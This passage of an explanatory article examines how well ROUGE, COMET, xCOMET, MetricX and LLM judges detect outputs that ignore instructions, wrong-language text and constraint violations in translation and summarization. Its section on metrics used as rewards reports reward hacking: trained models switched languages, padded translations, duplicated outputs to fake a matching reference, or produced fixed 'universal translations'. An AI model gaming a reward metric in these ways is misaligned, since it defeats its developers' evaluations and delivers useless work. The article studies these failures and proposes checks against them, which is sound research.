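Summaries that ignored the request therefore had about 70% as much overlap as a second attempt at the request for GPT-3.5, and 45% as much for GPT-4. On average, then, ROUGE scores do drop when a summary ignores the request. But the comparison probably overstates how well ROUGE detects the failure, because the two summaries written to the same request came from the same model, and a person or a different model would have phrased things less similarly. The averages also don't show how often a generic summary would score higher than one that followed the request.

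Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) tested ROUGE against human judgments in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*. They took 100 short documents, including emails, news stories and Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 write three instructions for each. Three models carried out each instruction, producing 900 outputs. At least three people rated each output, answering yes or no on whether it followed the instruction and scoring how well it did so from 1 to 5.

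According to one of the emails, the purpose of an agreement is to move some equipment from one company to another. When asked for this purpose, GPT-3.5 wrote that it "is not specified". The first nine words of its 11-word sentence match the opening of a correct 19-word answer from another model. With that answer as the reference, the output would have a ROUGE-L score of 0.60, even though it lacks the one fact the user wanted.

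Over the whole dataset, ROUGE did better than this case suggests. The researchers measured how often a metric would score a randomly chosen output that followed its instruction above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A combination of three ROUGE scores was right 79.5% of the time when GPT-4 had written the references. The best LLM judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, was right 81.7% of the time. Each figure had a margin of error of about two points. Length can't explain ROUGE's result, since counting the words in each output did worse than guessing.

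ROUGE also matched the judge at ranking the three outputs for the same instruction. It was worse at predicting the scores from 1 to 5, with a correlation of about 0.47 versus 0.60 for the judge.

Skopek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ROUGE does not effectively measure how well models follow instructions. That seems too harsh for the results with GPT-4's references, but they have good reason to be wary. When PaLM 2 wrote the references instead, ROUGE's figure fell to 71.1%, about ten points below what PaLM 2 achieved as a judge. ROUGE depended on the quality of the references, which had to be written for the exact instruction. A generic summary of the email would have helped little in checking whether an output gave the agreement's purpose.

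The human raters also disagreed fairly often, which limits how well any metric could do. They judged that 81 to 94% of each model's outputs followed the instruction, so failures were a small minority. The published results don't distinguish summaries of the wrong topic from incomplete or wrongly formatted ones, so they can't show which failures ROUGE missed.

There seems to be no comparable test of ROUGE on summaries from 2025 or 2026, but newer datasets would make one possible. In *InstructSum*, Nishida, Nishida and Saito (2026) wrote several instructions for each source text, so a summary written for one instruction could serve as a wrong-topic output for another. They also found that models' tendency toward polite, helpful responses often leads them to add irrelevant information.

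*Towards Quantitative Summarization Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 conference on information retrieval, introduces a benchmark that breaks both the instruction and the reference into individual points. It assesses whether a summary followed the instruction separately from whether it covered the key points and got the facts right. An accurate summary of the verdict could therefore do well on facts but fail on instruction-following because it doesn't report what the defence argued.

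## Scores learned from human ratings

On an overlap metric, the Canberra sentence scores higher for every word it shares with the reference. A learned metric such as COMET predicts the rating a person would give, so it could learn to give an answer a very low score as a translation even when most of the words match. Whether it does depends largely on its training examples.

### How COMET produces a score

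COMET starts with an *encoder*, a neural network that turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers). Rei and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa, which had learned to fill in missing words in many languages. Such an encoder tends to produce similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings, to some extent even across languages.

The encoder processes the source, the output and the reference separately. COMET then averages each text's token vectors into a single vector, giving *s* for the source, *o* for the output and *r* for the reference.

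COMET then compares the output's vector with the other two, position by position, by taking the absolute difference and the product of each pair of numbers. If *o* begins 0.9, 0.2 and *r* begins 0.8, 0.5, the differences begin 0.1, 0.3 and the products 0.72, 0.10. COMET joins everything into one long list:

*x* = [*o*; *r*; *o* × *s*; *o* × *r*; |*o* − *s*|; |*o* − *r*|]

The source appears only in the comparisons. Rei and colleagues left *s* itself out of the list because including it barely improved the results.

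Finally, a small network called a *regression head* turns *x* into one number, the score. Training adjusts the head and the encoder to reduce the squared difference between the score and a human rating of the same output. Researchers have released several trained versions, or *checkpoints*. Most of the experiments below use COMET-22 DA, which was trained on direct assessments.

The reference-free version, *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), joins the source and the output into one text and encodes them together, so the encoder can relate the words of one to the words of the other. The network that scores whole sentences receives no label for the target language. This was a design choice, since a companion network that marks wrong words gets a language tag in front of each text. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to mark minor, major and critical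 errors within the output, using the source, the reference or both.

### Outputs unlike the training data

Training makes COMET's score accurate only for outputs that resemble the training examples. Most of those examples are outputs of systems that competed at WMT, and nearly all of these outputs are genuine translations of varying quality. COMET also scores refusals, poems and answers to a question in the source text, but few if any human ratings of such texts influenced those scores.

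When a metric's training data has no relevant examples, its scores depend on patterns learned from the other examples. Zouhar and colleagues showed this by training a version of COMET on translations that each began with the year of the competition they came from. The average human rating in the training data was 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they scored the same test translations repeatedly, changing only the year in front, the average was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". The setup is artificial, but it shows that a feature unrelated to quality can change the score if it was associated with higher ratings in training.

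COMET also gives blank lines different scores depending on the source sentence. These scores should all be the same, because a blank line is equally useless as a translation of any source. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the variation to a learned bias about how hard each source is to translate, and think COMET's training data probably included no blank lines.

### Empty, unrelated and foreign text

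Zouhar and colleagues also measured how COMET scores outputs that are plainly not translations of the source. They started with the WMT 2023 test sets and the translations by Online-A, an anonymous commercial service. They replaced these translations with blank lines, with fluent but unrelated sentences, and with the same unrelated sentences after shuffling the words. The unrelated sentences were reference translations from the previous year's test sets, in random order. These are the average scores from COMET-22 DA, with a reference:

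| Output | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-A's translation | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Fluent, unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Blank line | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

COMET penalizes unrelated text heavily. A German sentence on the wrong subject, however well written, scores less than half as much as a real translation. But its score doesn't fall to zero, and what remains has little to do with usefulness. Shuffling the sentence's words lowers the score by another 0.129, although both versions are equally useless as translations. For translation into English, a blank line scores slightly higher than a well-written sentence on the wrong subject.

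A blank line scored higher than a real translation of the same source for 6 of 2,075 English sentences translated into Chinese. The reference-free checkpoint gave blank lines higher scores for German to English. They averaged 0.537, compared with 0.794 for Online-A.

The results for wrong-language outputs are more worrying. Online-A had translated the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so the researchers could swap one translation for another without changing the source or the reference.

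| Language requested | Correct language | Wrong languages | Unrelated sentence in the correct language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | Ukrainian 0.797, Chinese 0.536 | 0.463 |
| Ukrainian | 0.832 | Russian 0.807, Chinese 0.540 | 0.472 |
| Chinese | 0.862 | Russian 0.655, Ukrainian 0.644 | 0.435 |

If a user asks for Ukrainian and gets Russian, the output fails the task, but its COMET score drops by only 0.025. The Russian text still scores 93% of the way from an unrelated sentence to a correct translation. For Ukrainian in place of Russian, the figure is 86%. For Chinese in place of Russian, it is only 19%, so COMET penalizes a distant language much more, though it still scores the Chinese above an unrelated Russian sentence.

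This is probably mostly because the encoder gives similar vectors to texts that mean the same thing in related languages, which keeps the difference between *o* and *r* small. COMET needs this property to compare an output with a source in another language, so the side effect is hard to avoid. An overlap metric doesn't have this property, so it easily detects a change of alphabet.

A model that copies the source sentence also gets the content right but the language wrong. *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation* (2023) reports that a model could get a COMET score of about 70 out of 100 by doing this, and 34 by writing nothing.

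### Between unrelated and equivalent

An answer to the source question is related to the question but not equivalent to it. "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra" has the same topic as "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" and uses most of the same words, but it is a statement rather than a question. The substitution experiments suggest that its COMET score would fall between the 0.373 of an unrelated German sentence and the 0.837 of a typical translation, a range too wide to be of much use.

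Nobody seems to have published COMET, xCOMET or MetricX (Google's family of learned metrics) scores for answers of this kind. The test suite by Miceli-Barone and Sun would have been an obvious place for them, but it used BLEU, chrF++, language identification, the question-mark check and a GPT-4o model. Their public dataset includes reference answers in each target language as well as reference translations, so anyone could run COMET on the answers with little effort.

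The closest direct evidence involves a different wrong task. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several faulty outputs from a case where a model was supposed to translate an English sentence about the safety of gymnasts into Chinese. The scores come from xCOMET and MetricX, both used without a reference translation. xCOMET runs from 0 to 100 here, and MetricX runs from −25 to 0, with 0 as its best score.

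| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the source in English | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| Translation into Korean | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| Translation into Chinese with an invented addition | 81.06 | −2.05 |

The paper prints the 99.19 with a minus sign, almost certainly a stray dash, since xCOMET scores are not negative. If so, xCOMET rated the two outputs that did the wrong task far above the only one that did the right task. MetricX ranked the Chinese translation first, but only 0.31 points ahead of the Korean one on a 25-point scale.

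This is a single sentence, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem. Both wrong-task outputs also preserve the meaning of the source, whereas an answer changes it. The scores show that a modern learned metric can give near-perfect marks to an output that isn't a translation, but they don't establish how it would score the Canberra sentence.

### What the average conceals

Averaging can hide rare failures even when COMET penalizes them heavily. Suppose 2% of a system's English-to-German outputs are unrelated to the source and score 0.373 instead of 0.837. The average then falls by

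0.02 × (0.837 − 0.373) ≈ 0.009

from 0.837 to about 0.828. If the system also translates the other 98% slightly better, by just under 0.01 each, the average returns to where it was. For comparison, changing the year in front of the translations from 2019 to 2021 moved the average by 0.012.

A stricter metric would help only a little, because giving every unrelated output a zero would lower the average by just 0.017. Much of the problem therefore comes from averaging, and any metric that reports a mean will have it. Guerreiro and colleagues make the same point about hallucinations, citing a study that found only five in more than 100,000 translations from Microsoft's translation service.

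Checking the lowest-scoring outputs would expose the unrelated sentences, which score far below the rest. It would be less effective at catching outputs in a language related to the requested one. If a system wrote Ukrainian instead of Russian in one output out of ten, its average score would fall by less than 0.006, and many of the Ukrainian outputs would score as well as ordinary translations.

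### When the metric becomes the reward

These weaknesses matter more when developers use a learned metric to train a translation model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, the metric scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any mistake the metric fails to penalize can then become more common, even if the model rarely made it before.

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation into languages with few existing translations. They had no reference translations for the training sentences, so they used the 2024 version of MetricX, run without references, as the reward. A model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and training favoured those that scored above average. One of their starting models was LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual LLM.

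With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The metric had no information about which language the prompt requested, so it did not penalize the model for switching. Switching may have increased the reward, since models write some languages much better than others.

The researchers then added a language check. A program identified the language of each output and assigned the minimum reward, −25, if it was wrong. They also tried adding a score for *word alignment*, which measures how many words in the source have a counterpart in the output and vice versa. In this table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU designed to work across many languages:

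| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 |

The language check fixed the problem it was designed for, but the resulting model still had a lower spBLEU than the original. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to over-translation, meaning the model added content that was not in the source. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens, and only the model trained with word alignment produced translations close to that length.

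xCOMET did not reveal the remaining problem. Even with wrong-language outputs set to the minimum score, it rose from 65.73 for the original model to 70.84 for the one trained with MetricX and the language check. It was slightly lower, at 70.25, for the model with word alignment, which had by far the better spBLEU. A developer who trained on one learned metric and tested on another would have chosen the model that padded its translations.

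A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised its reward by writing every translation twice, which the larger models did not do. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which it receives in the same string of text. Liu and colleagues think the second copy acted as a perfectly matching reference.

Other projects have had similar trouble with COMET. Zouhar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to raise its COMET score produced "universal translations", fixed texts that scored well whatever the source. They also mention Unbabel-Tower70B, an entry to the 2024 WMT competition that used COMET to choose among its candidate translations. The system dominated the automatic metrics but did less well with human raters.

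Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can cause the problem even without training. To create substitute references for the 2026 competition, *In the Blind* generated up to 26 translations of each document and chose one by its combined rank on MetricX and CometKiwi, both run without references. A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay.

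The real errors were mostly in languages with a better-supported neighbour. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For Kazakh, 51 of 198 were in Russian. At least some candidates were in the right language, so the metrics were scoring the wrong-language texts above usable alternatives.

### How far simple checks help

Zouhar and colleagues recommend that, before averaging, evaluators give a score of zero to empty outputs and to outputs that a language identifier finds to be in an unexpected language. They also suggest comparing the results with BLEU or chrF, which would expose some other malformed outputs. These steps need few resources, and the results above suggest that they work well for the failures they target. *In the Blind* reports that subtracting a penalty for text identified as the wrong language reduced the number of flagged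 documents from 154 to zero. The average MetricX score hardly changed, because a candidate in the correct language with nearly the same estimated quality was usually available.

The checks depend on the accuracy of the language identifier. It confused Indonesian with Malay, so the checks also penalized correct Indonesian translations. Very short outputs and closely related languages are likely to cause the most errors.

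The Canberra sentence passes both checks because it is neither empty nor in the wrong language. A refusal in German would also pass, as would a German summary of a text that the user wanted translated in full. Detecting these failures still depends on the score itself.

### Whether newer metrics are better

Newer metrics have improved mainly because their developers added artificial bad translations to the training data. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found that learned metrics did not reliably detect fluent but unrelated text. They created training examples by pairing a source with a random reference in the correct language and giving the pair the worst possible score. They did the same for empty outputs and gibberish, and made milder examples by cutting off part of a translation.

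They tested the metric by measuring how often it scored a faulty output below its correct counterpart. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of faulty output | Without the artificial examples | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51.43% | 97.29% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81.00% | 98.71% |
| Truncated | 68.75% | 96.25% |

The final version also learned from a wider range of human ratings, which accounts for some of the improvement on unrelated and truncated text. But a version with the artificial examples but without the extra ratings did about equally well on both kinds of text. In the last stage of training, each type of artificial example made up only about one in 5,000 training examples.

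Their list of faults includes neither text in the wrong language nor text that answers the source instead of translating it. Liu and colleagues and *In the Blind* later found MetricX-24 very tolerant of wrong-language text. The same method could presumably teach a metric to penalize answers and refusals, but developers would have to anticipate each kind of failure, and the metric might not generalize to those they missed.

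Guerreiro and colleagues came closer to covering answers in the training data for xCOMET. In some of their artificial examples, they replaced a translation with an unrelated one similar in meaning to the source, so that being on topic would not be enough for a good score. They tested xCOMET on about 3,400 German-to-English translations, including hallucinations with no connection to the source. The larger version ranked such a hallucination below a randomly chosen other translation about 96% of the time, compared with 88% for COMET-22. The larger xCOMET also scored more than nine in ten of these hallucinations under 10 out of 100.

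This gives some reason to expect xCOMET to penalize an answer more than COMET-22 would. However, xCOMET was slightly better at detecting hallucinations overall without a reference. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on the reference and so gives a higher score to a hallucination that shares some of the reference's wording. An answer that repeats most of the question would share much more of that wording.

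Newer metrics still respond only weakly to a change of language. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) corrupted the references and left the outputs unchanged. Replacing a reference with a translation into a third language worsened the output's MetricX-24 score by an average of 0.78 points out of 25, while replacing it with a neighbouring sentence from the same document worsened the score by 7.11 points. The pattern was weaker in xCOMET, whose scores fell by 0.176 and 0.463 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1.

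This is only indirect evidence about wrong-language outputs. Both metrics also receive the source, so a small drop could mean they correctly gave less weight to a bad reference. But the small drop fits the other results, and Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that the multilingual encoders are the cause. The drop for xCOMET grew with text length, so the problem may be worst for short outputs.

Some recent metrics replace the trained regression head with a general-purpose LLM. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompted GPT-5.4 to score translations for this year's WMT metrics competition. They chose the prompt and model mainly for their ability to separate good translations from bad ones in data from earlier competitions. An LLM may well recognize when an output performs the wrong task, but those data contain too few such outputs to show whether it does.

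## Instructions about format, terms and tone

A translation can keep the full meaning of its source and still be useless to the person who requested it. Suppose an online shop stores its product texts as JSON and asks a model to translate them into German. The shop also asks the model to keep the JSON valid, translate "checkout" as "Kasse", and address customers with the informal "du". The model can violate any of these instructions with a very small change to the text, such as leaving out a comma, writing "Bezahlvorgang" instead of "Kasse", or using "Sie" instead of "du".

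Overlap metrics barely change in response to an error this small. If an output differs from a 200-token reference only by one missing comma, its BLEU score is about 98.7 out of 100, yet the shop's website can't load the file. A learned metric may not even receive the faulty part of the output. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate software documentation in XML, another structured format. They deleted all the markup before computing COMET because the metric's training data contained no structured documents. A broken tag therefore couldn't affect the COMET score, so they measured structure separately.

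Overlap metrics are more sensitive to glossary terms, at least when the reference uses them. *It Takes Two* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o translated English into German with and without a list of required terms. The list raised the share of required terms in the output from 43% to 98%, and BLEU rose from 38.2 to 48.1. The references presumably contained those terms, so each one that GPT-4o used added a match. But BLEU gives a required term no more weight than any other word, so a translation that omits the term can score just as high by matching more of the reference's other words.

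Models don't always use the terms they are given. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) cites a study of legal translation from Italian into South Tyrolean German in which the best model used the supplied terms only 64.5% of the time.

High quality scores don't guarantee the expected terminology either. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on specialist texts in Chinese and English. An LLM judge gave the finance translations an average of 92.0 out of 100, but they contained only 58% of the expected terms. Science and technology translations scored lower, at 87.7, but contained 66%. The systems had not received a list of terms, so the missing terms didn't violate a constraint, and some of the substitutes may have been acceptable. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) criticizes existing term measures for giving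 their best score only when a text translates every occurrence of a term the same way. A translation that spells out an organization's name once and then uses its acronym would lose points.

### A separate score for instructions

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the most detailed test of such constraints in translation. It contains 7,344 translation requests in seven languages: Chinese, English, German, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Of the requests, 4,506 contain one constraint and 2,838 combine two or three. A language model drafted each item, starting with the constraint and writing a source text to suit it. Professional linguists then rewrote unnatural phrasing and checked that every reference translation satisfied its constraints.

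| Constraint | What the output must do | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | contain the required terms | rule, with a judge as backup |
| Structured data | keep JSON, HTML, CSV or Markdown valid and its structure intact | rule |
| Layout | keep separators and placeholders | rule |
| Inline code | leave it untranslated | rule |
| Code tags | keep the markers around protected text | rule |
| Context | fit the background information provided | judge |
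| Style | match the requested tone or formality | judge |

The first five are hard constraints, which an output either passes or fails. A program looks for each glossary term in the output and fails the output if any is missing. Since a term may need a different ending in a German or French sentence, an LLM judge reviews the failures and can overrule the program. The last two constraints are soft. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scores them from 0 to 5, and Sun and colleagues divide the result by 5. They instruct the judge not to assess basic fluency.

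They combine the results for each item as follows:

instruction score = (product of the hard scores) × (mean of the soft scores)

Each hard score is 0 or 1, so a single failed hard check reduces the whole score to 0. Each soft score lies between 0 and 1. If a request has no constraints of one kind, the factor for that kind is 1.

The online shop example shows why they multiply the scores. Suppose the shop's request has four constraints: valid JSON, the term "Kasse", an informal tone, and consistency with a short description of the shop. One model returns invalid JSON but meets the other three constraints perfectly. Another returns valid JSON but gets mediocre soft scores.

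| | Valid JSON | "Kasse" | Context | Tone | Plain average | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Working file | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Both files have the same plain average, although the shop can use only one. The average would also be a poor reward for training. If the broken file's tone improved from 0.4 to 1.0, its average would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, so a model could increase its reward by improving the tone of files that nobody can open. Multiplying the scores instead keeps the reward at zero until the file works.

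Song and colleagues give a reason to score structural errors less strictly. An older measure, XML-BLEU, treats a document as untranslated if its structure differs at all from the reference. Their documents contain about 27 structural elements on average, so one misplaced formatting tag could make an otherwise good translation count as untranslated. They proposed a measure that gives partial credit to documents within five structural edits of the correct structure. The better measure depends on who or what receives the file, since a program may reject it over a single error, while a technical writer could fix the tag in seconds.

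Multiplication helps only within an item, because a model's overall score is still an average over items. An overall score of 80% could mean that one file in five is broken, or that every file works but the tone always gets 4 out of 5.

### How the two scores compare

Sun and colleagues tested 15 models and reported xCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET, alongside the instruction score. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

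| Model | Instruction score, one constraint | xCOMET, one constraint | Instruction score, several | xCOMET, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 40.92 | 70.21 | 7.46 | 52.74 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.58 | 80.16 | 57.23 | 66.44 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.48 | 82.64 | 78.81 | 69.29 |
| Hy-MT2 A3B | 91.94 | 85.55 | 75.80 | 74.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.95 | 83.31 | 84.53 | 69.65 |

From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the 27B one, the instruction score for single constraints doubles from 40.9 to 82.5, while xCOMET rises from 70.2 to 82.6. With several constraints, the instruction score rises more than tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that instruction following improves much faster with model size than translation quality does. This is plausible, but the two scores use different scales, and a 12-point xCOMET gain could be a large improvement in quality.

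Comparing how the two scores rank the models is safer. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is above 0.9 for both types of item. Sun and colleagues describe quality and instruction-following as only loosely coupled, which understates the link across the full range of models. Larger models tend to be better at both, so xCOMET can rank a very weak model below a very strong one without any information about the constraints.

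The agreement is much weaker among strong models. For the eight models with the best instruction scores on requests with several constraints, the rank correlation is only about 0.6, although a few models swapping places can change that figure a lot in such a small group. Models with similar xCOMET scores can differ widely in how well they follow instructions. On single constraints, Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, is 0.4 points behind Qwen3.5 27B on xCOMET but almost 8 points behind on the instruction score.

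A general test of instruction-following doesn't make up for what quality metrics miss. Sun and colleagues compared their scores with those from IFEval, a widely used English test with instructions that a program can check for compliance. The rank correlation was 0.92 across all the models but 0.65 among the top eight.

The clearest disagreement between xCOMET and the instruction score is over Tencent's translation model, Hy-MT2 A3B, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests with several constraints, Hy-MT2 has the higher xCOMET score (74.8 to 69.7), but Gemini has the higher instruction score (84.5 to 75.8). Someone choosing between them for the online shop would pick a different model depending on which score they used.

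Sun and colleagues work for the company that makes Hy-MT2, so their comparison calls for some caution. The model's technical report, *Hy-MT2* (2026), describes training that rewarded it for following instructions about terminology, formatting, style and context, which are much the same kinds of instructions the benchmark tests. This training may have helped it against other open models, but it can't explain why Gemini ranks higher on the benchmark's own instruction score. Gemini may have scored higher because it reasoned at length before answering. The technical report lists identical scores for Gemini and labels them as thinking-mode results, whereas the open models in IFMTBench answered directly.

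Hy-MT2's lead on xCOMET may also have little to do with constraints. Li and colleagues, also at Tencent, asked both models only to translate last year's English-to-Chinese competition texts. Hy-MT2 A3B led by 73.6 to 66.8 on xCOMET, although an LLM judge rated the two about equally, at 90.4 and 90.7. So xCOMET seems to favour Hy-MT2 even without added instructions. The reversal in IFMTBench shows that a quality score can be higher for the model that follows instructions less well, but it doesn't show that missed constraint violations caused the whole difference.

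Models did worst on structure when requests combined several constraints. Scores for keeping the structure intact fell from above 0.94 on single-constraint items to between 0.55 and 0.72, with Gemini at the top of that range. Most models had little trouble with layout and inline code. Some decline in the overall score is expected even if models handle each constraint as well as before, because a model that passes each of two independent hard checks 90% of the time will pass both only 81% of the time.

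Sun and colleagues also calculate an "alignment tax" for each model by subtracting its instruction score from its xCOMET score on single-constraint items. The tax is 29.29 for Qwen3.5 0.8B (70.21 − 40.92) and −8.64 for Gemini (83.31 − 91.95). They interpret a positive value as a sign that the model writes fluently but neglects the constraints, and a negative value as a sign that it gives up some fluency to follow them.

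The subtraction can't support this reading, because the two scores are on different scales. The instruction score reflects how fully an output meets its constraints, and xCOMET predicts a human quality rating, so equal numbers don't mean equal performance. xCOMET scores also depend heavily on the texts. Li and colleagues found that the same 22 systems averaged 96.2 on a general Chinese-to-English test and 63.5 on their specialist one. Moving to harder texts could therefore lower a model's "tax" by more than 30 points even if it followed instructions as well as before. There is also little sign of lost fluency, since Hy-MT2 A3B has a tax of −6.39 and the highest xCOMET score of all 15 models.

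### When following the instruction lowers the score

A metric can also make the opposite mistake and lower a translation's score because it follows the instruction. Merx and colleagues found this when they compared translations produced with and without an instruction about audience and tone. They used XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of xCOMET, and ChrF++, which counts shared characters and words. Their LLM judge saw the instruction and gave separate scores for how well each translation preserved the meaning and how well it fitted the instruction. These are the changes for Gemma 3 27B when it received the instruction:

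| Language | XCOMET-XL (0 to 1) | ChrF++ (0 to 100) | Judge, meaning (0 to 100) | Judge, fit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.014 | −6.9 | +2.4 | +9.3 |
| Indonesian | −0.028 | −8.6 | +4.7 | +15.1 |
| Ukrainian | −0.027 | −11.1 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Khmer | −0.041 | −3.7 | +1.2 | +7.9 |
| Javanese | −0.049 | −10.5 | +0.2 | +7.1 |

Both metrics fell in every language, but the judge's scores for meaning and fit both rose. The gains in fit were substantial, while the gains in meaning were small and not statistically significant for Khmer and Javanese.

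The judge and XCOMET-XL disagreed most on informal text. On 21 to 50% of items from conversations and social media posts and comments, depending on the language and type of text, the judge preferred the translation made with the instruction but XCOMET-XL scored it lower. For formal material such as how-to guides, this happened on closer to 10% of items.

One example is a sarcastic message to a friend, translated into French. Without the instruction, the model translated "I am glad that you agree" as "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which is accurate but stiff. The adapted version, "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", shares only "que" and "d'accord" with it. If the reference resembles the stiff version, the adapted one will match few of its words because it follows the instruction.

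XCOMET-XL also moved the wrong way when a small model failed. With instructions, Gemma 3 4B often wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese, and the judge's average rating for meaning fell from 43.3 to 25.2. ChrF++ fell too, from 35.2 to 20.6, but XCOMET-XL rose from 0.625 to 0.707. XCOMET-XL had fallen in Javanese for the large model, which adapted its translations as requested.

The size of the effect depends on the model. When Merx and colleagues repeated the comparison in Indonesian with Qwen3.5, the XCOMET-XL score fell by 0.018 for the 4B version but only 0.003 for the 27B version, which is too little to matter in most comparisons.

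### How far people confirm the judge

These findings depend on the LLM judge, so Merx and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones. In each of the five languages, one native speaker rated 160 translations for meaning and for fit with the instruction. The judge's ratings for meaning correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for XCOMET-XL and 0.35 to 0.51 for ChrF++. Agreement on fit varied more, from 0.54 in Khmer to 0.82 in French.

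This is good evidence that the judge is closer to these raters than the metrics are. But each language had only one rater, so it is impossible to know how far another native speaker would have agreed about tone. The study also reports how closely the judge's scores followed the human ones, but not whether the raters gave higher scores to the translations made with instructions, so the reported gain is measured only by the judge's scores. Google made both the judge and the Gemma models, which could create a shared bias, although the results for Qwen3.5 make this less of a worry.

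The problem may instead lie with the references. Merx and colleagues noticed that the references in their main test set were rather formal. If the instruction asks for a casual message and the reference uses the formal "vous", any metric that rewards similarity to the reference will favour a translation that ignores the instruction. In that case, the solution would be to write suitable references rather than change the metric.

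Formal references probably explain part of the decline, especially for ChrF++, which compares the output only with the reference. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because something similar happens without a reference. Merx and colleagues' judge produced the ratings above without the references. When they also withheld the instruction, the French gain of 2.4 points in the meaning score became a loss of 2.3, and the Khmer gain of 1.2 became a loss of 3.4. The judge apparently scored requested changes as mistranslations. However, no human rated the translations without seeing the instruction, so the lower scores may partly reflect real departures from the source that the judge did not penalize when given the instruction.

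*Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) is a second case without references. Kayano and Sugawara took statements of corporate philosophy from the investor reports of 33 Japanese companies and translated them into English with Google Translate. They then had ChatGPT revise the translations to suit a specified purpose, audience and tone.

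Two professional evaluators marked errors in both versions. The revision cut the average error score from 1.82 to 0.38 in one evaluator's marking and from 2.29 to 1.03 in the other's. Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance or accounting, ranked five translations of each statement by overall appeal. The revised version had the best average rank, and the raw Google translation had the worst. Yet CometKiwi, a reference-free metric, scored the Google translation higher than the revised version, at 0.830 against 0.810.

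The difference in CometKiwi scores is small, less than the variation between companies. The human evaluation also favoured style, since its error formula weighted a style error about twice as heavily as an accuracy error. And the readers couldn't see the Japanese, so they wouldn't have noticed if an appealing sentence had changed its meaning. Still, the result fits the manual analysis in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which found that automatic metrics agree with human judgement fairly well overall but miss differences in register and tend to score literal translations higher.

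Researchers could test the rival explanation directly by having translators write new references that follow Merx and colleagues' instructions, then scoring the same outputs again. If XCOMET-XL then ranked the adapted translations higher, the old references would have been the main problem.

### Whether a translation metric should measure instructions

Kayano and Sugawara think translation quality can't be judged apart from what the client wanted. They cite Skopos theory and the definition of quality behind MQM, the error-marking method that WMT has often used. According to that definition, a good translation is as accurate and fluent as its audience and purpose require, and meets any other agreed specifications. On this view, using "Sie" in a text that should use "du" is a translation error.

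Developers use metrics to choose and train models, so if following an instruction lowers the score, they will tend to select models that ignore instructions. Tencent's training reward for Hy-MT2 avoids this by scoring errors of meaning and failures to follow instructions on the same scale. An LLM judge starts at 100 and subtracts 10 to 20 points for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. A translation in the wrong language, or a failure to translate, gets zero.

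The argument against a combined score is that it makes failures harder to diagnose. If a model's score drops from 90 to 80, a developer can't tell whether it has started to mistranslate or to use the wrong pronoun. Instructions also vary between users, while almost everyone wants the meaning preserved, so a score for meaning alone is easier to compare across projects. Some constraints don't need a learned metric either. A simple program can check whether a JSON file is valid, for example. IFMTBench reports the instruction score and xCOMET separately.

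Separate scores work well for file formats, because a program can check the file without evaluating the translation. Tone is harder to separate from meaning, because a change made for tone, such as the added "finalement" in the French message, also alters the meaning.

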